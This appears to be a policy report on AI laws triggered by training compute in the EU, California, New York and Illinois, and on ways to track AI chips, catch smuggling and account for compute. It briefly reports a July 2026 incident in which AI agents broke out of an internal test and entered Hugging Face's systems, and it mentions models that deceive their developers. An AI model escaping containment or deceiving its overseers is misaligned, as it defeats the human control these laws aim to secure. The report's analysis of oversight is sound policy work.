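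Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers, with a maximum of €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving false information in reply to a formal request, which would include a false compute figure. Under its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2, 2025.

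### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their definitions. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. That total includes the revenue of companies that own it or that it owns, so a small laboratory inside a large corporation counts as large. A frontier developer whose annual revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 gets the extra duties in January 2028.

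The combination of the two criteria has these results for three imaginary companies:

| Largest model | Revenue last year | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| 2×10^26 operations | $2 billion | all |
| 2×10^26 operations | $400 million | basic transparency reports and incident reports |
| 8×10^25 operations | $2 billion | none |

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the full text of California's law, requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Such an incident could involve a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. About every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from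 models they use internally.

Every frontier developer has to publish a short report when it releases a frontier model. The report includes the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers also have to include a summary of their risk assessments.

All frontier developers also have to report "critical safety incidents". But the civil penalty clause in California's law and the two later laws covers only large frontier developers. The company with $400 million in revenue would break the law if it didn't report an incident, and the attorney general couldn't seek a penalty under that clause.

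The definition of an incident is narrow too. A developer that loses control of a model has to report this only if someone dies or is injured, the damage is catastrophic, or the model deceived the developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes how a group of AI agents broke out of an internal test in July 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No one is known to have been hurt, so the developer may not have had to report the breakout under this definition unless the agents had deceived it.

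#### What New York adds

Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It follows California's definitions and, unlike the legislature's 2025 version, doesn't cover models distilled from a frontier model. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter about reporting incidents. The 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait for an internal investigation to end before reporting.

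Large developers must also register by filing a statement with their names, addresses, contacts and main owners. They renew it every two years and share the cost of the state's oversight. The portal opened on November 10, 2026, and the deadline is January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A new office in the Department of Financial Services, called DIGIT, handles registration and incident reports, and the attorney general has set up a separate unit to bring cases.

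#### What Illinois adds

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that, starting January 1, 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer from having a financial interest in the auditor or making the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, and the developer publishes the auditor's report with redactions.

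A developer that doesn't register in Illinois would owe $1,000 per day under the same version. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to have to register. Even the $3 million penalty for a repeated violation is at most 0.6% of revenue. The state penalties are therefore much weaker than the EU's 3%, although a court case would presumably also damage a developer's reputation.

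Only the state can sue over most violations. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California lets employees sue if a developer retaliates against them for reporting a danger. New York's law has no whistleblower protection, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Whistleblower protection matters for the compute threshold because a company's own staff are most likely to notice if it undercounts a training run.

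### Congress and other countries

No U.S. federal law sets a reporting duty based on training compute. Executive Order 14110 set one at 10^26 operations, but since President Trump revoked it, that threshold has remained only in state laws and in bills such as Representative Trahan's Frontier Act. In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Department of Energy for evaluation before release, with fines of at least $1 million per day for failing to do so.

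If Congress passes a reporting law, the state laws allow each state to designate a federal rule on incidents that is at least as strict as its own. Developers can then follow the federal rule instead.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and its decree sets a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers of systems above the threshold must assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life and send the results to the science ministry.

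China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, base duties on the type of service rather than on training compute. A provider has to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers a public service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The rules can therefore cover a small public chatbot but not a huge model that a company uses only internally.

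### Who has to disclose the count

Besides notifying the Commission, a provider in the EU must keep technical documentation that includes the training compute and training time, and must hand it over on request. Neither the notification nor the documentation is made public.

The Commission has to rely largely on what the provider tells it. It may ask for more information, and since August 2026 it may also test the model. But such a test measures what the model can do and gives only a rough idea of how many operations were used to train it. The Act doesn't require an independent check of the provider's count or give the Commission routine access to records from the data center's equipment.

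The American laws don't require companies to report a compute figure. California's transparency report has no item on compute, and New York's registration form covers owners and addresses. A company that registers in New York reveals that it has a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not whether training took 1.1×10^26 operations or fifty times as many. New York's office could require the figure without a new law, because the registration statement must contain "all the information required by the office". The Illinois bill gives its agency the same power.

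The Illinois audit comes closest to an outside check, but it covers the framework, the transparency reports and the other duties in the same part of the law. The definition of a frontier model is in a different part. Still, an auditor who wants to confirm that a developer has published a report for every frontier model should look at the models the developer left out. If the developer says one of these took 9×10^25 operations to train, the auditor would need to see how it calculated that number. The bill entitles auditors to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, so they could ask for the calculation, though whether they will won't be known until the first audits.

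The audit applies only to developers that accept they are covered, so it doesn't help find a company that never declares itself. An official who suspects that an unregistered company has trained a frontier model would have to start from outside estimates, which can be off by a factor of 3 or more.

### How many models and companies are above the thresholds

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations, from 12 developers. The first was OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023. During 2024, developers announced about two such models per month. At that pace, the total would pass 60 by the end of 2026. The pace has probably risen, since chips have become faster and cheaper.

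The American threshold of 10^26 still covers far fewer models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counted "only a handful" above it in 2026. Epoch AI had projected in 2025 that there would be ten by then, so the known number is at or somewhat below the projection. But developers increasingly keep their training compute secret, so some models above the threshold may not be on any public list.

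The forecasts for later years are much higher. Crowell & Moring cite a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast the totals for the end of 2028, with 90% confidence intervals:

| Threshold | Models by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 45 to 148 |

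The number of companies grows more slowly than the number of models, because most developers release several. The number of companies matters more for the state laws, since each company writes one framework and pays for one audit. The EU requires a notification for each model, so the Commission could have to handle dozens a year.

### Does training compute pick out the right models?

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter, not as a measure of danger, because it correlates with capability and developers can estimate it in advance. Pistillo and colleagues make much the same case in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* and add that outsiders can, in principle, check the number.

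Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She concluded that current thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller models beat a year later. By the usual formula, training Falcon took about 3.8×10^24 operations, while training Llama 3 8B, one of the models that beat it, took about 7×10^23. A threshold between those figures would have covered Falcon but not the stronger Llama model.

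#### Efficiency

Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modeling halves about every eight months. Grok 4 took an estimated 5×10^26 operations in 2025. At the estimated rate of improvement, a developer could match it with 10^26 operations after about 19 months, in early 2027, just after the New York and Illinois laws take effect. The rate is an average over many years with a wide margin of error, but even if it were half as fast, developers could match today's best models within a few years using less compute than a fixed threshold.

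DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, came close to OpenAI's o1, then among the best reasoning models, on tests of mathematics and programming. Training it took only about 4×10^24 operations, less than half the EU threshold and a twenty-fifth of the American one, so neither threshold would have required DeepSeek to report it.

The supporters can reply that a filter only has to catch the first model with a new ability. OpenAI released a preview of o1 four months before R1, and a regulator who examined o1 would have known to expect models like R1. This is a reasonable defense of the filter as an early warning, though four months is a short time for a government to prepare. It is weaker as a defense of the duties themselves, because nobody has to write a framework or report incidents for a later model trained with less compute, even if anyone can download it and remove its safeguards.

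#### Distillation

DeepSeek also used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to train smaller models from other companies. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens and the model went through them twice, this training took about 3×10^21 operations. Training the base model had taken roughly a thousand times as many, and the two together come to about a third of the EU threshold.

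Distillation is a harder problem for the supporters than gradual efficiency gains, because a developer can distill a model within days of finishing the larger one. Now that New York has dropped its rule on distilled models, the American laws do not require a frontier developer to publish anything when it releases a distilled model trained with less than 10^26 operations. The developer is still subject to the incident rules because of the larger model, if that model was trained or is available in one of these states.

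#### Compute used after training

OpenAI's o3 shows how much a model can gain from longer reasoning without more training compute. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version on visual puzzles that are easy for people and had been hard for AI. The model solved 75.7% of them at the standard setting and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation to answer.

Ranking models by training compute works less well for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier and was weaker on most tests. OpenAI had started from a smaller model and focused more on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, because reinforcement learning would soon need enormous amounts of compute as well. If so, the laws should still cover models trained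 this way, because reinforcement learning counts toward the compute total.

#### What remains of the correlation

Training compute is still a good guide to the relative capability of models when their compute differs by a factor of a thousand. No model trained with 10^22 operations competes with the best ones. Compute is a much less reliable guide when the difference is within about a factor of ten, as R1 and GPT-5 show, and the legal disputes will be about models that close in compute.

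The correlation is also now hard to test at the frontier. Models improved a great deal in the year after Grok 4, but no larger training run had become public by mid-2026. Developers may have found better methods, or they may have trained with more compute and not published the amount. The state laws could have settled this question by requiring developers to report training compute. Because they don't, legislators will have to review their thresholds without knowing how much compute was used to train the models above them.

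The supporters' other argument, that compute is measurable in advance, is stronger. A developer can estimate compute from its planned chips and training time, and uncertain items, such as synthetic data, rarely change the total by a factor of ten. No one can measure a model's abilities before it exists. Compute can exceed the plan if training goes well and the developer extends it, but then the notification just comes later.

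### Proposed remedies

#### Moving the threshold

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new act of parliament, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. An early version of *SB 1047* (California State Assembly), which was later vetoed, would have had a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, set the compute threshold from 2027 on. The bill itself fixed a minimum training cost of $100 million.

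A minimum cost automatically raises the compute threshold as computation gets cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, $100 million buys about 1.4×10^26 operations. If computation per dollar doubles every two years, as they have it, the same amount buys about 5.7×10^26 four years later. The state laws replaced this criterion with the developer's revenue, which is easier to look up but doesn't change the compute threshold.

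Another option is a relative threshold, such as one covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning calculated that this would capture a steady 14 to 16 models per year from 2025 to 2028, which a regulator could plan for. But applying the rule requires knowing the size of the largest run, and a developer can't be sure in advance whether a competitor's bigger model will free it from its reporting duties.

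Whether a fixed threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its aim. It has to rise as chips get cheaper if the aim is to cover only a few leading companies, but fall as training gets more efficient if the aim is to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability. Between 2025 and 2030, the first aim might call for 10^28 operations and the second for 10^24. A legislature has to choose one aim before it can update the number sensibly, and none of the four laws makes that choice explicit.

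#### Testing capabilities

Hooker and others would rather combine measurements of several model properties into a risk score. A direct test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is more informative than the number of operations used to train it. The EU already lets test results override compute. Providers can use them to rebut the presumption that a model above the compute threshold poses systemic risk, and the Commission can use them to designate a model below it.

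Such tests have serious drawbacks as the only trigger. A developer can run them only after training the model, so nobody would have a duty to protect it from theft during training. Every developer would also have to run the tests or show that it doesn't need to, including the many small developers that a compute filter would exempt. Results also depend on how much effort the tester makes. The same o3 model scored almost 12 percentage points higher with a larger computing budget, and a developer that wants a low score can test with a small one.

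Tests therefore work better as a second step, after a filter that is easy to apply, as Heim and Koessler propose. The filter could be set lower than 10^26 operations if the first duty were only to run a few standard tests and report the results. A threshold of 10^24 would have covered R1, but it would also have applied to perhaps several times as many developers.

#### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest that the law should apply to companies that spend above a set amount on AI research and development, for example $1 billion per year. A company that spends this much is likely to be working on powerful models, however it combines training, distillation and longer reasoning. The law would cover its internal models as well as those it releases. Accountants already audit company spending, but usually without separating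 AI research from other work.

The $500 million revenue criterion in the state laws is a partial step in this direction, but it misses companies without products. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that an OpenAI co-founder started in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and had no product. Even if it trained the largest model in the world, it would have only the basic duties.

New York legislators want to close this gap with a second bill, introduced at the end of October 2026. The "RAISE Act 2.0" would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion over three years developing frontier models. Fox-Sowell reports that these companies would have to tell the state every quarter how much of their AI research they have automated, and let state-licensed examiners assess their safety work. DIGIT could also limit the compute a company uses for training and automated research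 if necessary to reduce a catastrophic risk.

This last power would require far better measurements than the present laws do. To check that a company stays below a limit, DIGIT would have to know each week how many chips the company uses, including those it rents in other states, and what share of them is training models. A single estimate made before training, accurate to within 30%, would be of little use.

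A spending criterion could also miss some capable models. DeepSeek put the rental cost of the final training run for V3, the model on which R1 is based, at $5.6 million. Its total spending was certainly much higher, but a company that copies others' methods could build a similar model for far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is therefore better suited to duties about how a company is run, such as security and internal oversight, than to duties that should apply to every model with a particular ability.

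## Checking how many chips there are and where

None of the four reporting laws requires an outsider to count a developer's chips, but a treaty that limits AI development would depend on such a count. Enforcing an export rule that allows a chip to go to Malaysia but not to China requires a similar check of where the chip went after it left the port.

In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, compare eight proposals for international agreements and sort their measures by task. Inspectors have to make sure that newly made chips go into monitored facilities, find existing chips elsewhere, and check that nobody uses the monitored chips for anything forbidden. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of chip locations, but only three include inspections of chip factories and only two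 include a way to detect illegal trade. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that researchers have concentrated on chips that are already under control.

### From the factory to the data center

Chips are easiest to count at the factory, because few companies make them. TSMC makes almost all the processors and does most of the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

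An inspector can estimate how many chips a foundry has made from the number of silicon wafers it used. A standard wafer is 300 millimeters across and has room for about 63 processors of the H100's size. If between 60% and 80% of them are good enough to sell, 10,000 wafers yield between 380,000 and 500,000 chips. The foundry's test records would narrow that range, and memory deliveries provide a second count. Each H100 carries five stacks of HBM, so 440,000 chips, the middle of the range, need 2.2 million stacks. If the memory makers had delivered 2.5 million, the inspector would have to ask about the other 300,000, enough for 60,000 more chips. They might be in storage or have been ruined during packaging. Both counts rely on company records, but to hide chips from both, a foundry in Taiwan and memory makers in South Korea and the United States would all have to falsify their records consistently.

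A finished chip has a serial number. Nvidia's data center chips since the H100 also contain a private key, a secret number the chip can sign messages with to prove its identity.

Chips are harder to track once they are sold. Nvidia sells many of them to server makers, which sell to distributors or cloud companies, so Nvidia's invoices often don't name the final owner. For example, Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips that Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips to China, had bought through hardware partners. That count was 50,000 too low, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarized in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

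Customs records come from a different source, so they can expose a gap like this. In the same investigation, Bloomberg used Malaysian trade records to show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, worth about $787 million. That is about $45,000 each, a believable price for one chip, so the figure probably counts chips, not servers. A customs record shows that goods entered a country, but not whether they stayed there, and it doesn't cover sales within the country.

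Public records identify the owners of most leading AI chips but the locations of far fewer. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners it couldn't identify. Its list of large data centers covers only 15% of all the chips, or about 3 million.

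Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more research could identify most of the remaining owners and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is not very reassuring, because a million H100s at 40% utilization would reach 10^26 operations in about three days.

### Registries and inspections

A chip registry would list every chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would have to report each sale or move. To find missing chips, inspectors would need to pick serial numbers from the registry and ask to see those chips. They would also need to pick chips in the data center and look them up, in case some were never registered.

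Inspectors don't have to look at every chip. As in the laboratory tests of exported chips, a random sample of about 300 gives a 95% chance of catching a problem that affects 1% of them. If only 0.1% are missing, the sample has to be about 3,000. A site with 100,000 chips that loses 100 a month could therefore pass several small inspections in a row, even though it would lose 1,200 chips in a year.

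Inspectors should read the serial numbers electronically, because labels can be changed. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a US smuggling case in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and replaced labels, so an inspector who only counted servers would have found the expected number.

If inspectors visit sites on different days, the owner can move chips between them so that some are counted twice. Inspectors can prevent this by recording serial numbers, visiting sites at the same time, or arriving without notice. Between visits they can rely on security cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that governments could start such inspections right away, since they need no new technology. Inspectors would still need permission to enter the data centers, which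 may be harder to get than the technology.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip with a private key can also give evidence of its location over the internet. It works like this:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

The number is random so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The signal travels to the chip and back, so

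greatest possible distance = ½ × reply time × signal speed

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server receives the chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel both ways. The chip may be much closer, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign the reply. If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometers away. Even if the signal traveled at the speed of light in air, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, the limit would be 1,500 kilometers.

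The same test is much harder to pass in Hanoi, which is about 140 kilometers from the Chinese border. A server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to show that the chip is not in China. Using several servers helps, because the chip has to be within the maximum distance that each server's reply time allows.

Location checks based on signal timing are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, as cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even small router delays affect the estimate. This is accurate enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of a city's data centers it is in.

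An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but not closer. Forwarding the server's message to a chip in another country doesn't help, because the detour takes time. The main weakness, Scher and Thiergart explain, is the chip's private key. Someone who extracted it could put it in an ordinary computer near the server, and that computer would answer correctly wherever the chip was. They therefore think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on the method.

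Even with a secure key, a chip's reply doesn't show who is using it. A company in Shanghai can rent a chip in Malaysia, and the reply will correctly show that the chip is in Malaysia. A chip that doesn't reply may be broken, switched off or smuggled. If a site has 100,000 chips and 2% fail in a year, inspectors have to account for 2,000 chips that don't reply, and would probably have to ask the owner to produce the broken ones.

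### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require checks on where exported chips are. Representative Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as this is practicable with techniques available when the act becomes law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals as the options for meeting this requirement.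 These differ a great deal in strength. An attestation is the company's own word, so if the department accepted that alone, the act would add another declaration without a way to verify it.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a layperson's reading of the bill, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. The objection is fair, but the department could still make the visits unannounced under that wording.

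The feasibility of tracking is also disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, though they never put this in writing. The two statements may be about different things. It is easy to make a chip answer a message but much harder to stop a government with good laboratories from extracting the chip's key, and the bill doesn't specify how strong the protection has to be.

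The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the act would cost the government about $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That is little for supervising a trade in which one customer can import $787 million of chips in a month, so the Commerce Department would presumably leave most of the work to the exporters.

By December 2026 the Chip Security Act was part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text on December 8 and that the House could vote within days. The text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) lists the Chip Security Act as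 one of three chip bills included in the defense bill. The defense bill was not yet law then, and negotiators may have changed details of the act's March version.

### Nvidia's tracking software

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States must use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia gave no start date. The software uses server readings and communication delays to assess whether chips are at their authorized sites. It already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

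At that size, Fleet Intelligence covers about half a percent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's data. That is enough to learn how the method performs in ordinary data centers, for example how often the software loses contact with a chip that hasn't moved. It is less useful as a test of the method against smugglers, who are unlikely to install the software. Server readings also come from machines that the customer controls, so they are weaker evidence than a signature made inside the chip.

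*Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also send people to check sites in person. This should help with chips that don't respond, but the inspectors will work for the company that sold the chips, so a government that relies on them is trusting the seller instead of the buyer.

### Finding data centers from outside

Registries and location signals only cover chips that someone has declared. To find the others, a government has to look for buildings that could house them. Data centers use a lot of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat, so the clearest sign from above is the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how it changes with size:

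| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 megawatts | rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | about 1 megawatt | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | about 0.1 megawatts | small outdoor units beside a 12-meter container | similar units on 43% of US commercial buildings |

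A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space. Cooling towers are unusual on buildings that small. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 43% of larger ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts. They base this on a test of a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The test included no data centers between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. The result also doesn't show how many ordinary buildings the program would mistake for data centers, which matters a great deal when searching a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten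 list their reliance on a single analysis as a limitation and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records can help locate data centers, because a data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But aluminum smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a total capacity of about 10,300 megawatts, or 75 megawatts each on average. A steady load of 10 megawatts is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it isn't enough to identify a data center. The government also needs the utility's cooperation to see the records, and a site with its own generators may not appear in them.

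All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

Most of the limits in the proposed agreements would cover sites far too small to find by satellite or from the air. One proposal would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, which is two servers. Two others would require a license above 10^17 or 10^18 operations per second, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s at 16 bits. Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion for different reasons and recommend tracking chips instead of searching for data centers. They add that developers can train a model across many small sites, so finding the large ones might not be enough.

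Tracking new chips doesn't locate the millions that companies already own. If a treaty secured the supply chain, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began, but they would have to find nearly all of them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first part of an agreement to fail as its limits get lower. Their more optimistic view of the other tasks depends on large assumptions. They consider only technical feasibility, leave out consumer graphics cards, and don't examine how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

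### From megawatts to operations per second

Once someone has found a data center, they can roughly estimate its computing speed from its power. The largest data center in operation in September 2026 was Colossus 2, which xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimated its IT power, which covers the servers and the network but not the cooling, at 946 megawatts.

The calculation below assumes that the site is filled with racks of 72 B200s and that each chip has a 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion operations per second. Each rack draws roughly 120 to 140 kilowatts. The low and high columns use illustrative margins, including 15% for the power estimate.

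| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power (megawatts) | 800 | 946 | 1,090 |
| Share used by the racks of AI chips | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| Power per chip, including its share of the rack (kilowatts) | 1.95 | 1.8 | 1.65 |
| Number of chips | 349,000 | 473,000 | 628,000 |
| Peak speed (16-bit operations per second) | 8.7×10^20 | 1.2×10^21 | 1.6×10^21 |

The high estimate is 1.8 times the low one, but reaching either one would require all three errors to go in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the combined error is about 18%, or 85,000 chips either way.

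A wrong guess about the type of chip can matter more than any of these errors. If the same racks held H100s, which need about 1.25 kilowatts each including their share of the server, there would be about 680,000 chips, but their total speed would be only 6.7×10^20 operations per second. Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents gives 946,000 H100-equivalents, or 9.4×10^20 operations per second. Companies also often finish the electrical supply before all the chips arrive, so the site may have more power than its chips currently use, which would make every figure in the table too high.

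This is accurate enough for a reporting threshold. Even at the low estimate, Colossus 2 is more than eight times the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second. But it is not accurate enough to check a declaration, because 85,000 undeclared B200s could perform 10^26 operations in two weeks at 40% utilization. An inspector would need to go inside and read serial numbers.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

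In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers had to extrapolate from reported cases and other indirect evidence.

Another possible way to estimate the number of smuggled chips is to count the chips in Chinese data centers and subtract those that arrived legally or were made in China. Small errors in either number become large errors in the result. If China had 1.1 million chips and 0.9 million were legal, and both figures were accurate to within 10%, the number of smuggled chips could be anything from zero to 400,000.

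Prosecutions are better documented but show only the cases that investigators found. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a large American server maker, with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A week later the Justice Department announced a case against two Americans and a Chinese national, which the Washington Examiner describes as a plot to send 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million to China. That is about $283,000 per chip, six times what Megaspeed's GB300s cost and close to the price of a server with eight chips. If the 600 items were such servers, they contained 4,800 chips. Adding up reported cases without checking whether they count chips or servers could make the total wrong by a factor of eight.

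#### Megaspeed

The investigation of one company, Megaspeed, has tested most of these methods. AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, US agents inspected Megaspeed in person and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026.

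Nvidia says the sales ban has been in place ever since and that it has sent Megaspeed only parts and replacements, with the Commerce Department's permission. The 17,544 GB300s in the Malaysian trade records arrived five months after the ban began. Nvidia's statement and the records can both be true if the chips came through another seller, but then the ban didn't keep new chips from reaching Megaspeed. The GB300s have a combined TPP of about 1.05 billion, 88 times the limit BIS has since set for supplying Chinese companies from a foreign data center.

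Nvidia's physical checks were also inconclusive. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything in place. A month later, it said it had checked more warehouses and that they held the missing hardware, but it didn't say how many chips were there. Nvidia also told the US government that it had visited eight data center operators, and two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

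None of this proves that the chips went to China. Megaspeed may have moved them, stored them or resold them within Southeast Asia. A registry with serial numbers would have narrowed the possibilities, because inspectors could have looked for particular chips instead of comparing totals. The most useful evidence came from customs records, which neither Nvidia nor Megaspeed had compiled.

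## Checking what chips are used for

An inspector who has counted every chip in a data center still doesn't know what the chips calculate. The operator knows, but won't want to open its systems to outsiders, because its models' parameters are worth stealing and its users' conversations are private. The inspector therefore has to check the operator's account of its work without seeing the parameters or the conversations.

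*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this task into four checks: that the operator did the work it declared, that this work complies with the rules, that the known chips did nothing else, and that there are no hidden chips. A cheater will exploit the weakest check, so the whole system is roughly as good as that check.

### Accounting for chip-hours

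To check that the known chips did nothing else, the inspector can compare the time they had with the time the declared jobs needed. This is called compute accounting. For example, 10,000 H100s running for 30 days have

10,000 × 30 × 24 = 7.2 million chip-hours

Suppose the operator declares jobs that add up to 6.9 million chip-hours. The other 300,000, about 4%, could have gone to repairs, crashed runs, small tests or idle time between jobs, or to a hidden training run. At 40% of peak speed, 300,000 chip-hours come to 4.3×10^23 operations, nearly as many as it took to train Covenant-72B. A gap of this size every month adds up to about 5×10^24 operations in a year, half the EU threshold.

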